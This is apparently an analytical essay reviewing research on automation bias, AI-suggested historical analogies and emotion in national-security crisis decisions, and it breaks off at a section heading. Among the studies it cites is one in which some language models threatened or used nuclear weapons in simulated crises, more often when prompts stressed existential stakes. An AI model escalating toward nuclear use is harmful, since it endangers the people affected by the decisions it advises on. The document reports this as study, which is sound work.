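Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their distinguishing features, and practised five times with feedback on each answer. They then did ten more rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

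After most answers, the survey offered advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and participants could change their answers. The survey described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with a modest amount, and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this rise and fall from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

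The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it counts changes towards right advice as well as wrong. The differences are modest, and few participants were at the expert end. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 got full marks on both of the survey's questions about AI. Skill at the task made a similar difference. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who got every practice round right. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

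In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited all 529 students in a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check an answer against a guide showing the wings and tail.

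| Easier rounds with AI advice | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first and last percentages in each column differ because they are shares of different totals. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the rounds, including about half in which the advice was right and following it could do no harm. The bottom row covers only rounds with wrong advice. It comes from a regression, a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues used to adjust for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Counting only those rounds roughly doubles the rates, to 18 per cent (143 errors in about 796 rounds) and 8 per cent (20 errors in about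 258 rounds). The bottom row is the relevant one for a commander who wants to know how often people will follow a machine's wrong advice. The cadets did so less than half as often as the public, although their figure rests on only about 20 mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues' figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative than they look, because they appear to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the numbers of rounds in their table are about what the experiment would produce without that selection. They took the figures to show that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice, and that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

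The cadets were right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds. If they did as well in the easier rounds, correct advice contradicted them in only about 60 of some 258 rounds, and they accepted it in 29, or about half. The public were right in 52 per cent of the practice rounds and, by the same method, accepted only about a fifth of the correct advice that contradicted them. The cadets may therefore have been less averse to good advice as well as less prone to follow bad advice. These estimates could be well off because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the similar figures of 44 and 45 per cent don't establish similar levels of aversion.

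Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military and AI training may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference to the cadets.

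But West Point also selects its students, and people who choose a military career may differ from other young people before any training. Members of the public in nine countries took the survey in 2022, while the cadets, all from one American academy, took it in 2025, by which time chatbots had become common. The cadets had not commanded anyone in combat, and mistakes on the short survey had no consequences.

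The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who got no advice had no chance to change their answers. It would miss someone who stops watching because a system has given no warning.

### A wrong assistant and a time limit

People followed wrong advice much more often in a University of Pennsylvania experiment. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

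Some participants could ask a chatbot for help, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71 per cent when it was set to give the right answer and 32 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one. Those with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77 per cent compared with 65, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

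The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. Over half of unaided answers were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. The experiment is also relevant to a crisis because the chatbot's errors often matched people's first hunches, and a crisis assessment may well repeat what its reader already suspects.

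Shaw and Nave then tested time pressure on 485 people by giving some of them 30 seconds per puzzle. When people had no help, the limit cut their accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72 per cent) as without it (75 per cent). They followed its right answers less often under the limit, at 67 per cent compared with 80, perhaps because some ran out of time.

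A combined analysis of three experiments did find that, among people who had received a wrong answer from the chatbot, a time limit roughly tripled the odds of accepting it rather than overriding it and solving the puzzle. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tenfold increase. Under the limit, people corrected the chatbot's mistake 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent across all the experiments. In another 14 per cent of cases under the limit, they rejected its answer but gave a wrong answer of their own. Time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to work out the right answer more than it increased their willingness to accept the chatbot's.

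In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group overrode 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without the money or the feedback overrode 20 per cent. So people can become more careful, but even those who got both the money and the feedback accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

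Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between these results and the 8 or 18 per cent in the aircraft experiment. The aircraft participants had to give an initial answer before seeing any advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. The 80 per cent also covers only people who chose to ask for help, and the chatbot gave reasons, while the aircraft adviser gave only a label. A leader who first learns of a military build-up from a machine-written summary is in much the same position as the people who asked the chatbot first.

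### What officers and crisis experts do

Evidence from serving officers is mostly about attitudes. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judge hypothetical options whose features are varied at random to show which ones affect their choices. Kahn and colleagues cite it, together with a survey of cadets, as evidence that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This is somewhat reassuring, but an officer who prefers a closely supervised system on a questionnaire may still approve its output unread at the end of a long shift.

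Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe an exercise that came closer to a crisis meeting. They were then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and they asked experts on technology and on the region to work through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain the likely consequences.

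The experts immediately asked how the AI system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh had expected AI to speed up decisions, at least in part, but concluded that it might slow them down. A delay could make a government lose the initiative, but it could also give people time to notice a mistake.

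Participants in the discussion also gave reasons to worry about too much trust. One expert compared having an AI in the room to having Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, at the table. An analyst might hesitate to contradict an adviser with that reputation, particularly when time is short, and the group could settle on the machine's view without much argument. An AI owned by the Defense Department might also give that department more influence over the outcome than the State Department, which has less money to build one.

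The workshop had no comparison group, and Chivvis and Kavanagh give no counts of who said what. The assistant was imaginary, so nobody had to deal with a fluent, specific but wrong answer. Experts invited to discuss the risks of AI are also especially likely to question it. The workshop shows that a group with time and specialist knowledge can treat a machine as one adviser among several, but the Patriot crew didn't have the time or anyone else to ask.

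### From aircraft to intentions

In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' aircraft identification experiment, participants who doubted the AI could check its advice by looking again at the tail. The researchers left the harder rounds out of their main analysis because one feature was completely hidden, so participants couldn't verify the advice. Judging whether a neighbour's army is exercising or preparing to invade is more like those harder rounds, so the cadets' low error rate comes from conditions that someone judging intent doesn't have.

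The experiments suggest that people rely on advice more when a task is hard and when they doubt their own ability. If so, they would rely more on machines when judging an adversary's intent. But the participants had only just learned to recognise a wing shape and had no long-held opinions about it, whereas a prime minister may have negotiated with an adversary for years and feel quite sure of what the adversary wants. The national security professionals who discounted the algorithm's advice in Logg and her colleagues' study may be a better guide to how a prime minister would react.

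Confirmation bias may also affect which advice a leader accepts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2022. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched common stereotypes about ethnic groups, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm had recently made them wary. No comparable experiment has tested how heads of government treat forecasts of war.

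People who cannot check an answer have to judge the adviser instead. The cadets did this when they gave more weight to advisers that the survey called well tested, and the Carnegie experts did it when they asked how the assistant worked. This is sensible if the description of the adviser is accurate. In the aircraft experiment the description did not help, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, whatever they said about the adviser's training. A military buyer faces a similar problem if a system has passed extensive tests at recognising launchers and the supplier then offers it for predicting attacks.

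It may be impossible to tell whether someone trusts a forecast of intent too much, because that depends on the system's accuracy, and nobody knows how accurate a system that forecasts wars between major powers would be. If it gives a 70 per cent chance of attack and no attack comes, the forecast may still have been sound. Checking it would require many similar forecasts, to see whether attacks followed about seven in ten of them, and there are too few such crises. Leaders also rarely get the immediate feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants.

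Errors of omission are a particular concern for a system that watches for rare attacks. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Because attacks are rare, staff could work with a warning system for an entire career without seeing it make a mistake, and still have no evidence that it could recognise an attack.

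## What changes when a machine supplies the historical comparison?

A leader who can't check a forecast of war can still compare the situation with an earlier one. A historical analogy is the inference that a present case resembling a past one in some respects will also resemble it in others. Leaders have usually drawn these comparisons from memory or heard them from advisers. Software can now supply them too, by naming a precedent or by using past cases to calculate a probability.

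### How an analogy works

In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) set out reasoning by historical comparison in three steps: situation X led to outcome Y in the past, today's situation resembles X, and therefore it will lead to something like Y. The last step holds only if whatever made X lead to Y is also present today.

Psychologists distinguish surface similarity, a match in visible features, from structural similarity, a match in causes. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) gives the example of a drone maker that plans to charge customers by the flight hour. Managers may think first of cheap printers and expensive ink, because both businesses combine a durable machine with repeated payments. But the printer company profits from the ink, while the drone maker would have to pay for maintenance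 itself. The drone maker is more like Rolls-Royce, which keeps ownership of some jet engines, charges airlines by the flight hour and bears the cost of breakdowns.

People quickly recall past cases that look similar, but checking whether the causes were also similar takes longer. The historian Ernest May concluded in 1973 that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that occurs to them without testing it. Jervis added that people remember how an event ended better than why, and prefer comparisons with events from their own careers or the last war.

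### Vietnam, 1965

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued in *Analogies at War* (1992) that an analogy can do six things for a decision maker. It can define the situation, indicate the stakes, imply a remedy, and help rate each option by its chance of success, its morality and its dangers. Khong's main case was President Lyndon Johnson's decision to fight a ground war in Vietnam.

By July 1965 South Vietnam was losing to communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. Johnson could withdraw, hold on with the 75,000 troops he had committed, or send many more. His advisers disagreed about which past event the war resembled:

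- In Korea in 1950, the communist North invaded the South. American-led forces drove the invaders back and then advanced north, which brought China into the war. The fighting ended in 1953 close to where it had begun.
- At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war followed within a year.
- At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces captured a French garrison, and France gave up the war.

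The table puts the three comparisons in terms of Khong's six tasks.

| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A communist state attacks its neighbour | An expansionist power tests its opponents | A Western army fights a nationalist movement |
| Stakes | Trust in American promises | A much larger war later | Limited, since France recovered |
| Remedy | Send troops | Resist at once | Negotiate a way out |
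| Chance of success | Good | Good, if resistance comes early | Poor |
| Morality | Right to defend a victim | Wrong to abandon a small country | Doubtful, as in a colonial war |
| Danger | China may intervene | Delay strengthens the enemy | Long losses and division at home |

Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, asked at a White House meeting on 21 July 1965 whether his colleagues couldn't see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich". George Ball, the under secretary of state, had spent months arguing against both Korea and Munich as guides. In a 1964 memo he pointed out that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend and an enemy army that had crossed a border, and that it had none of these in South Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, attacked Ball's own comparison with France in Vietnam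 in a memo of 30 June 1965. Bundy wrote that France had been a colonial power with a divided public, and that the United States was not.

Johnson sent the troops, and Khong concluded from the documents and from interviews that the Korean analogy had influenced Johnson and his advisers most. It also helps explain why they raised the pressure on North Vietnam gradually and did not invade it. They remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border.

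Korea looked more like Vietnam on the surface, as a divided Asian country with a communist north and an American ally in the south. But American success in Korea had depended on a front line that an army could hold and a government that most of the population obeyed, and South Vietnam had neither in 1965. Ball's analogy therefore looks better, though partly with hindsight. The fear of China was reasonable, and when South Vietnam fell in 1975, two years after American troops had left, it fell to tanks and regular divisions from the North, much as South Korea nearly had in 1950.

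### Cuba, 1962

Three years earlier, officials had used an analogy to argue for restraint. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he and most of his advisers at first favoured bombing them. His brother Robert, the attorney general, later wrote that he had passed the president a note saying that he now knew how Japan's prime minister Tojo had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. Ball also argued that a surprise attack would put the United States in Japan's position. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison false because Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow against placing such weapons in Cuba.

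Kennedy had also recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how European governments stumbled into war in 1914, and he worried about doing the same. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, preferred a different precedent. He told the president on 19 October that a blockade would be "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

Kennedy chose the blockade. Six days after he announced it, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In Khong's terms, the comparison with Pearl Harbor affected the judgement of morality, and the comparison with 1914 affected the judgement of danger. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) cites a similar distinction by the political scientist Dominic Tierney between strategic analogies, which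 shape the response, and moral ones, which concern its ethics.

Acheson had a point about Pearl Harbor, but Robert Kennedy's analogy probably helped. Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about, so an air strike followed by an invasion could have started a nuclear war. The analogy didn't reveal that danger, but it gave the president a reason to wait, and the delay turned out to matter more than the reason for it. An adviser who drew the more usual lesson from Pearl Harbor, never to let an enemy strike first, could have used it to argue for bombing.

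### Do leaders choose analogies to justify decisions?

Analogies may have little influence if leaders pick them to defend choices they have already made. During the 1956 Suez crisis, the British prime minister Anthony Eden wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower that Egypt's seizure of the canal was like Hitler's early moves in the 1930s. Eden wanted American support for military action, and Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies against Hitler. Mumford argues that politicians have used analogies this way much more since the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also shows how members of one administration drew different lessons from Vietnam as they planned the war on terror. Colin Powell remembered a war without a coherent strategy, while Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, objected to pauses in bombing because they "smacked of Vietnam".

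Khong answered that officials in 1965 used analogies in private meetings and secret memos as well as in speeches. *Analogies and Metaphors and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a survey of research, likewise treats analogy as part of how policymakers think and as "much more than 'cheap talk'". Private use is only partial evidence that analogies shaped officials' thinking, because officials also have to persuade colleagues, as Lodge was surely trying to do when he mentioned Munich.

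The limits on the war are better evidence that analogies affected decisions. If Johnson's advisers had wanted only an argument for sending troops, they could have left out the inconvenient memory of China's intervention in Korea. Instead, they let it restrict what the military could do. In 1965, officials' existing views probably made some analogies more attractive to them, and those analogies then affected the details of their decisions. Ball, who had worked with the French government during its war in Vietnam, may have been drawn to the Dien Bien Phu analogy by his existing views and then influenced by it.

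### What experiments have found

In the third study in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether details with no bearing on the right policy could change a decision by recalling a past war. He asked 42 political science undergraduates to recommend a response to an invented international crisis. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars, and others read one that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response. They didn't think the crisis resembled that war any more than the other students did, so the details seem to have influenced them without their noticing.

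Forty-two students is a small sample, and later results are weaker. Ghilani and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,282 people, mostly in Belgium, France and Britain. In the first two, participants read that either the harsh Versailles treaty of 1919 or appeasement at Munich had helped cause the Second World War. They then read a news article that described American policy in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as either tough or conciliatory, and predicted what Iran would do. Applying the lesson of Munich should have led them to expect a worse response to a conciliatory policy, and applying the lesson of Versailles a worse response to a tough one.

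Across all four experiments the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation it was 0.24, which is still small. The weaker effect among better-informed people may not apply to leaders, because the participants were not experts, and Ghilani and colleagues note that case studies often show knowledgeable officials relying on analogies. One of the four experiments also deserves less weight, because its raw averages point in the opposite direction from the adjusted averages behind its main result.

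Effects are larger when a president uses an analogy to defend a policy. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024; published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, 2026) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. All participants read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's response. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Some participants also read that the president had compared the invasion to Munich.

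On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It improved their opinion of the president's personal qualities by about twice as much. Analogies to Vietnam and the American war in the Philippines had no significant effect, probably because the president used them to argue against overthrowing Iran's government, while the proposed policy was a limited strike.

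In the first two experiments, the comparison group read no justification, so some of the 7.4-point difference may come from hearing any reason at all. The third experiment tested this by having the president justify the same Taiwan policy with the Munich analogy, gut feeling or the advice of government experts. The analogy won more support than gut feeling and about as much as expert advice. A president with a good analogy might therefore win about as much support as one with a sound intelligence estimate, although respondents were judging a president's choice and had no evidence about an adversary to weigh.

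Real speeches have had less effect. In *Your Past is my Present*, Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025) showed people in several countries excerpts in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared the Russian invasion to events in their own history. The excerpts stirred emotion in every country but raised support for aid only in Israel.

### Models that compare without naming a case

A predictive model that scores troop movements also draws on past cases, but it stores them as numerical weights. If it reports a 60 per cent chance of attack, that figure may reflect Egypt in 1973, Iraq in 1990 and many autumns without an attack, and the reader can't see how much each contributed. Ball could write that South Vietnam was not Korea because his colleagues had named Korea, but an adviser who doubts the 60 per cent has no named case to dispute. Engineers can estimate which training examples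 influenced an output, but a prime minister is unlikely to see the results in time.

One advantage is that a model that draws on hundreds of cases won't give one famous case the weight that Korea had in 1965. A developer could also let users see the cases. *What is Escalation?* (2024) proposes software that would match an unfolding crisis to the past crises with the most similar sequence of events and show policymakers how those turned out. The software could also report that the crisis has no close historical match, which human advisers seldom tell a president.

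Such a tool would still match crises by what governments did, not what they wanted, so in October 1973 its closest matches would have been Egypt's earlier exercises. The proposed measure of escalation is also odd for this purpose, because it counts an action as escalatory if it makes a crisis last longer. An invasion that ended a crisis in two days could count as calming it.

### Precedents from a language model

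Language models can name the precedents they offer, so a reader can dispute those precedents. In *Past Meets Present*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how well models find historical analogies. They gave two models 20 events with well-known analogies, such as Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 160 events without a standard answer, including 50 wars. When the models answered directly, they tended to make stereotyped comparisons and sometimes invented events.

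The best method had one copy of the model propose five candidate events and another criticise them, while the software checked on Wikipedia that each event had happened. On average, this method scored about 5 to 7 per cent higher than direct answers on the researchers' similarity scale. The models, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3.1, are long out of date, and current ones probably invent fewer events.

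Li and colleagues scored each analogy on topic, background, process and result, and gave the result more than a third of the weight. The main difficulty in applying this test to a crisis is that nobody knows the result yet, and a better model would not fix that. Finding a past event that ended the same way as a known one is a different task from finding one that helps predict how a crisis will end.

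Puranam and colleagues tested whether a model can tell a good analogy from a bad one. They gave each of 199 business students and 60 separate runs of GPT-4 two stories and one of two business problems. In one story, a doctor aimed weak beams of radiation at a tumour from several directions. This story matched the problem of a factory that no single transport route could supply. In the other, sailors believed that dolphins push drowning people towards land, because nobody heard from those the dolphins pushed out to sea. This story matched the problem of a training scheme that had impressed only the employees who finished it.

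After a hint that one of the stories could help, GPT-4 reported using the right story in all 30 runs, but also the wrong one in 29. The students reported using the right story 30 times out of 92 and the wrong one 12 times. GPT-4's errors usually came from surface similarities, such as linking dolphins to a factory because both were near the sea. It still solved the problems much more often than the students, so its reports of which story it had used were a poor guide to the quality of its answers.

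These results are for GPT-4 as of September 2024, on puzzles with nothing at stake, and newer models may be more selective. Without the hint, GPT-4 never reported using either story. The hint's effect matters most for a crisis, because a staff officer who asks "which past crises does this resemble?" gives a model a similar hint and is likely to get some precedents whether or not any fits.

Puranam and colleagues suggest that models should propose analogies and people should judge them. The students in their study were better than GPT-4 at rejecting a wrong story, which supports this. But the students also missed the right story two-thirds of the time, and a leader with a favourite analogy may reject useful ones that the model proposes.

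The precedents a model proposes will depend on its knowledge of history. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 benchmark on which language models showed moderate knowledge of world history, with weaker results for Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. A model trained on thousands of books that mention Munich and few about a border dispute in the Sahel will probably offer Munich more often. Even so, it can draw on far more cases than most advisers can, and a user can ask it for obscure ones or ones that ended peacefully.

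Models may also repeat a slanted version of an event. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) describes a test of this on 500 contested events from 45 countries. One is China's 1979 offensive into Vietnam, which official Chinese accounts describe as a successful "self-defensive counterattack". An adviser who compared a new border clash with 1979 would draw a different lesson from that account than from one describing a large invasion.

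The way a user describes a crisis can also change a model's answer. Researchers do not seem to have tested this with precedents, but they have tested other changes in wording. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), adding phrases about existential stakes and the size of the weapons raised the share of answers in which DeepSeek threatened or used nuclear weapons from 16 to 24 per cent. Claude's share rose from 9.6 to 10.7 per cent, which could be chance. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models tended to negotiate when a dispute was about gains and to match the opponent's move when it was about losses.

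*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by contrast, found that models given the same Cold War setting behaved very differently from one another in simulated nuclear crises. Its author concluded that their training had mattered more than the historical cues. Some models therefore seem to adopt a user's framing more than others do.

Some models also rely on a pattern after it has stopped holding. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,417 questions about past events, letting them search only a fixed collection of 15 million documents. Their company, FutureSearch, then examined some of the worst forecasts. One was about the European Union's nuclear sanctions on Iran, which the EU had amended in February, April, July and September 2025. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 followed this pattern and gave a forecast of 95 per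 cent, although the situation had changed. FutureSearch chose this example because the forecast had failed, so it can't show how common the error is.

Nobody appears to have tested how well language models choose precedents for leaders in a real crisis, or what leaders do with them. Old crises make poor test cases because it is hard to stop a model from using its knowledge of how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome doesn't reliably make it reason that way. The paper therefore studied a crisis that began after the models' training had finished.

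### One mobilisation, two precedents

Suppose a country moves 100,000 troops to its neighbour's border and calls it an exercise. Analysts report fuel convoys and cancelled leave. Two staff officers separately ask a language model to summarise the reports, and each summary includes one historical precedent.

The first statement is that Egypt also described its build-up in October 1973 as an exercise, and then attacked. The second is about Brasstacks, an Indian exercise near Pakistan's border in 1986 and 1987. It involved hundreds of thousands of troops and alarmed Pakistan into moving its own forces, but the two governments negotiated a withdrawal. Both statements are true, and both precedents match the new case in its visible features.

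A vivid historical comparison can change a reader's prior more than a single case should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff has a list of 20 comparable build-ups, 2 of which led to an attack, and that the new reports are three times as probable if an attack is coming as if one is not. Adding 1973 as one more case raises the prior from 2 in 20 (10%) to 3 in 21 (14%). A reader struck by the comparison may give it the weight of ten cases, which raises the prior to 12 in 30 (40%).

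| How the reader uses the precedent | Chance of attack before the new reports | Chance after them |
|---|---|---|
| No precedent, only the 20 cases | 10% | 25% |
| October 1973 as one more case | 14% | 33% |
| Brasstacks as one more case | 10% | 24% |
| October 1973 as worth ten cases | 40% | 67% |
| Brasstacks as worth ten cases | 7% | 18% |

If readers count each precedent as one case, the two summaries lead to estimates of 33 and 24 per cent, which would probably call for the same precautions. If they count each as ten cases, the estimates are 67 and 18 per cent, and one government may mobilise while the other waits. If 1973 and Brasstacks were already among the 20, neither should change the estimate.

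A precedent can deserve more weight than an ordinary case if the causes of its outcome are also present in the new crisis. Sadat attacked in 1973 because he thought a limited war could break a deadlock, so a reader could ask whether the country in the new crisis has a similar goal and whether its leaders think they are running out of other ways to reach it. If both are true, 1973 might reasonably count as several cases. The troop numbers and the official claim of an exercise can't settle these questions, because they fit Brasstacks just as well.

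The precedent may also change how the reader interprets later reports. A repeated assurance that the troops are exercising sounds like deception to a reader thinking of 1973, but like an attempt to calm things down to one thinking of Brasstacks. If the country would issue the same assurance whether or not it planned to attack, hearing it should not make either reader more certain.

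## How do fear, anger and stress change the reading of a warning?

Two leaders can judge the same warning differently because one is frightened and the other is angry. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, says in Columbia News' *'Inside the Situation Room' Bridges the Gap Between Politics and Academia* (2026) that leaders interpret the same intelligence differently depending on their emotional state as well as their beliefs. She draws on case studies, but psychologists have also tried to measure the effect.

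An emotion is a fairly brief reaction to something in particular, such as fear of a missile attack. A mood is weaker, lasts longer and need not be about anything. Stress is the strain people feel when demands outrun their ability to meet them. Stress often comes with fear, but an officer following five radio channels at once can be under heavy stress without being afraid.

Psychologists distinguish between emotions that arise from the decision itself and incidental emotions, which people carry over from something else, such as a quarrel at home. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (2021) points out that most experiments use incidental emotions. In a crisis, though, much of the fear comes from the adversary, and some of it is justified.

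### Fear and anger in experiments

Although fear and anger are both unpleasant, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner predicted in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that they would affect judgement differently. Frightened people feel that events are uncertain and beyond their control, while angry people feel sure of what is going on and able to do something about it. Lerner and Keltner expected these feelings to carry over into other judgements. *Replicating the relationship between emotions and judgments of risk* gives the example of someone who becomes afraid of nuclear war and then grows more pessimistic about unrelated risks.

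Lerner and Keltner compared people who were generally fearful or angry, and induced the two emotions in the laboratory. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options. Angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks, and their estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave Lerner a chance to test the theory outside the laboratory. Schneier (2008), in *Security Perception*, quotes her explanation that the people she studied after the attacks, unlike her earlier volunteers, had strong feelings about the danger and plenty of information about it. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the study, in which 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 took a survey at home in November 2001. The researchers randomly assigned them to anger, fear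 or sadness. Participants wrote about what in the attacks made them feel that emotion most strongly, then saw a picture and heard an audio clip. The anger material showed people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, and the fear material warned of anthrax and bioterrorism. Participants then estimated the chance of eight events in the next year, including being hurt in a terrorist attack and catching flu.

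Lerner and colleagues reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) that fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. The emotions people already felt followed the same pattern. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), angry people also supported tougher policies. The Washington Post (2003) reported, for example, that fearful people tended to favour better ties with the Muslim world, while angry people tended to favour deporting foreigners without valid visas.

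Both groups greatly overestimated the danger, so anger made people's estimates more accurate, but it would have made them less accurate if another wave of attacks had been coming. The design has a weakness, because a report about anthrax frightens people and gives them a reason to expect anthrax. But the emotions also shifted estimates of routine risks such as flu, which suggests the information in the clips wasn't the whole explanation.

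Later results are mixed. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (December 2025) repeated three of the 2001 experiments online with 780 Americans. Fear and anger still had opposite relationships with optimism in general, and with optimism about good and ambiguous events. The findings for bad events and for choices between safe and risky options did not replicate. Chambers (2024) reviewed the work in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* and also found mixed support. The two findings that did not replicate are the ones closest to a military warning, which concerns a bad event and requires a choice between risks. But the replication did not repeat the experiment that induced emotions, so it provides little evidence about the national study.

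The effect of fear and anger on choices also seems to depend on how researchers describe the options. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* (2015), people gambled less after seeing frightened faces and more after seeing angry ones, but only when the researchers described the options as gains. The result may not apply to a warning of attack, which describes losses.

The risks leaders take in a crisis depend on what other people will do. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012) reports experiments that induced fear or anger in participants, then offered them choices with real money at stake. With lotteries, fearful participants were more cautious than angry ones, as in earlier work. When the outcome depended on another person's decision, angry participants were more cautious. This is one set of experiments with small stakes, but it is a reason not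 to assume that an angry president will always take more risks.

Feelings about a particular adversary may matter more than feelings in general. Mandel and Vartanian, in *Bush vs. Ben Laden*, studied how threatening people found either George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden. A negative emotional state raised the perceived threat by making people feel more negatively towards the man they were judging. Anger at an adversary could therefore make an attack seem more likely, even if anger makes people more optimistic about their own prospects.

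Emotion can also change how much evidence a leader requires before acting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calm analysis puts the chance of an attack at 65 per cent. A leader thinks that striking first by mistake would be four times as bad as failing to strike first when an attack is coming, so he should strike only if the chance is above 80 per cent. Fear might raise his estimate to 75 per cent, which is enough for an alert but not for a strike. Anger might lower his estimate to 55 per cent but make the two mistakes seem equally bad, which lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. He would then strike, even though anger had made an attack seem less likely. Lerner told NPR that angry people feel "they themselves will prevail", which would lower the threshold in this way.

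### Stress and narrowed attention

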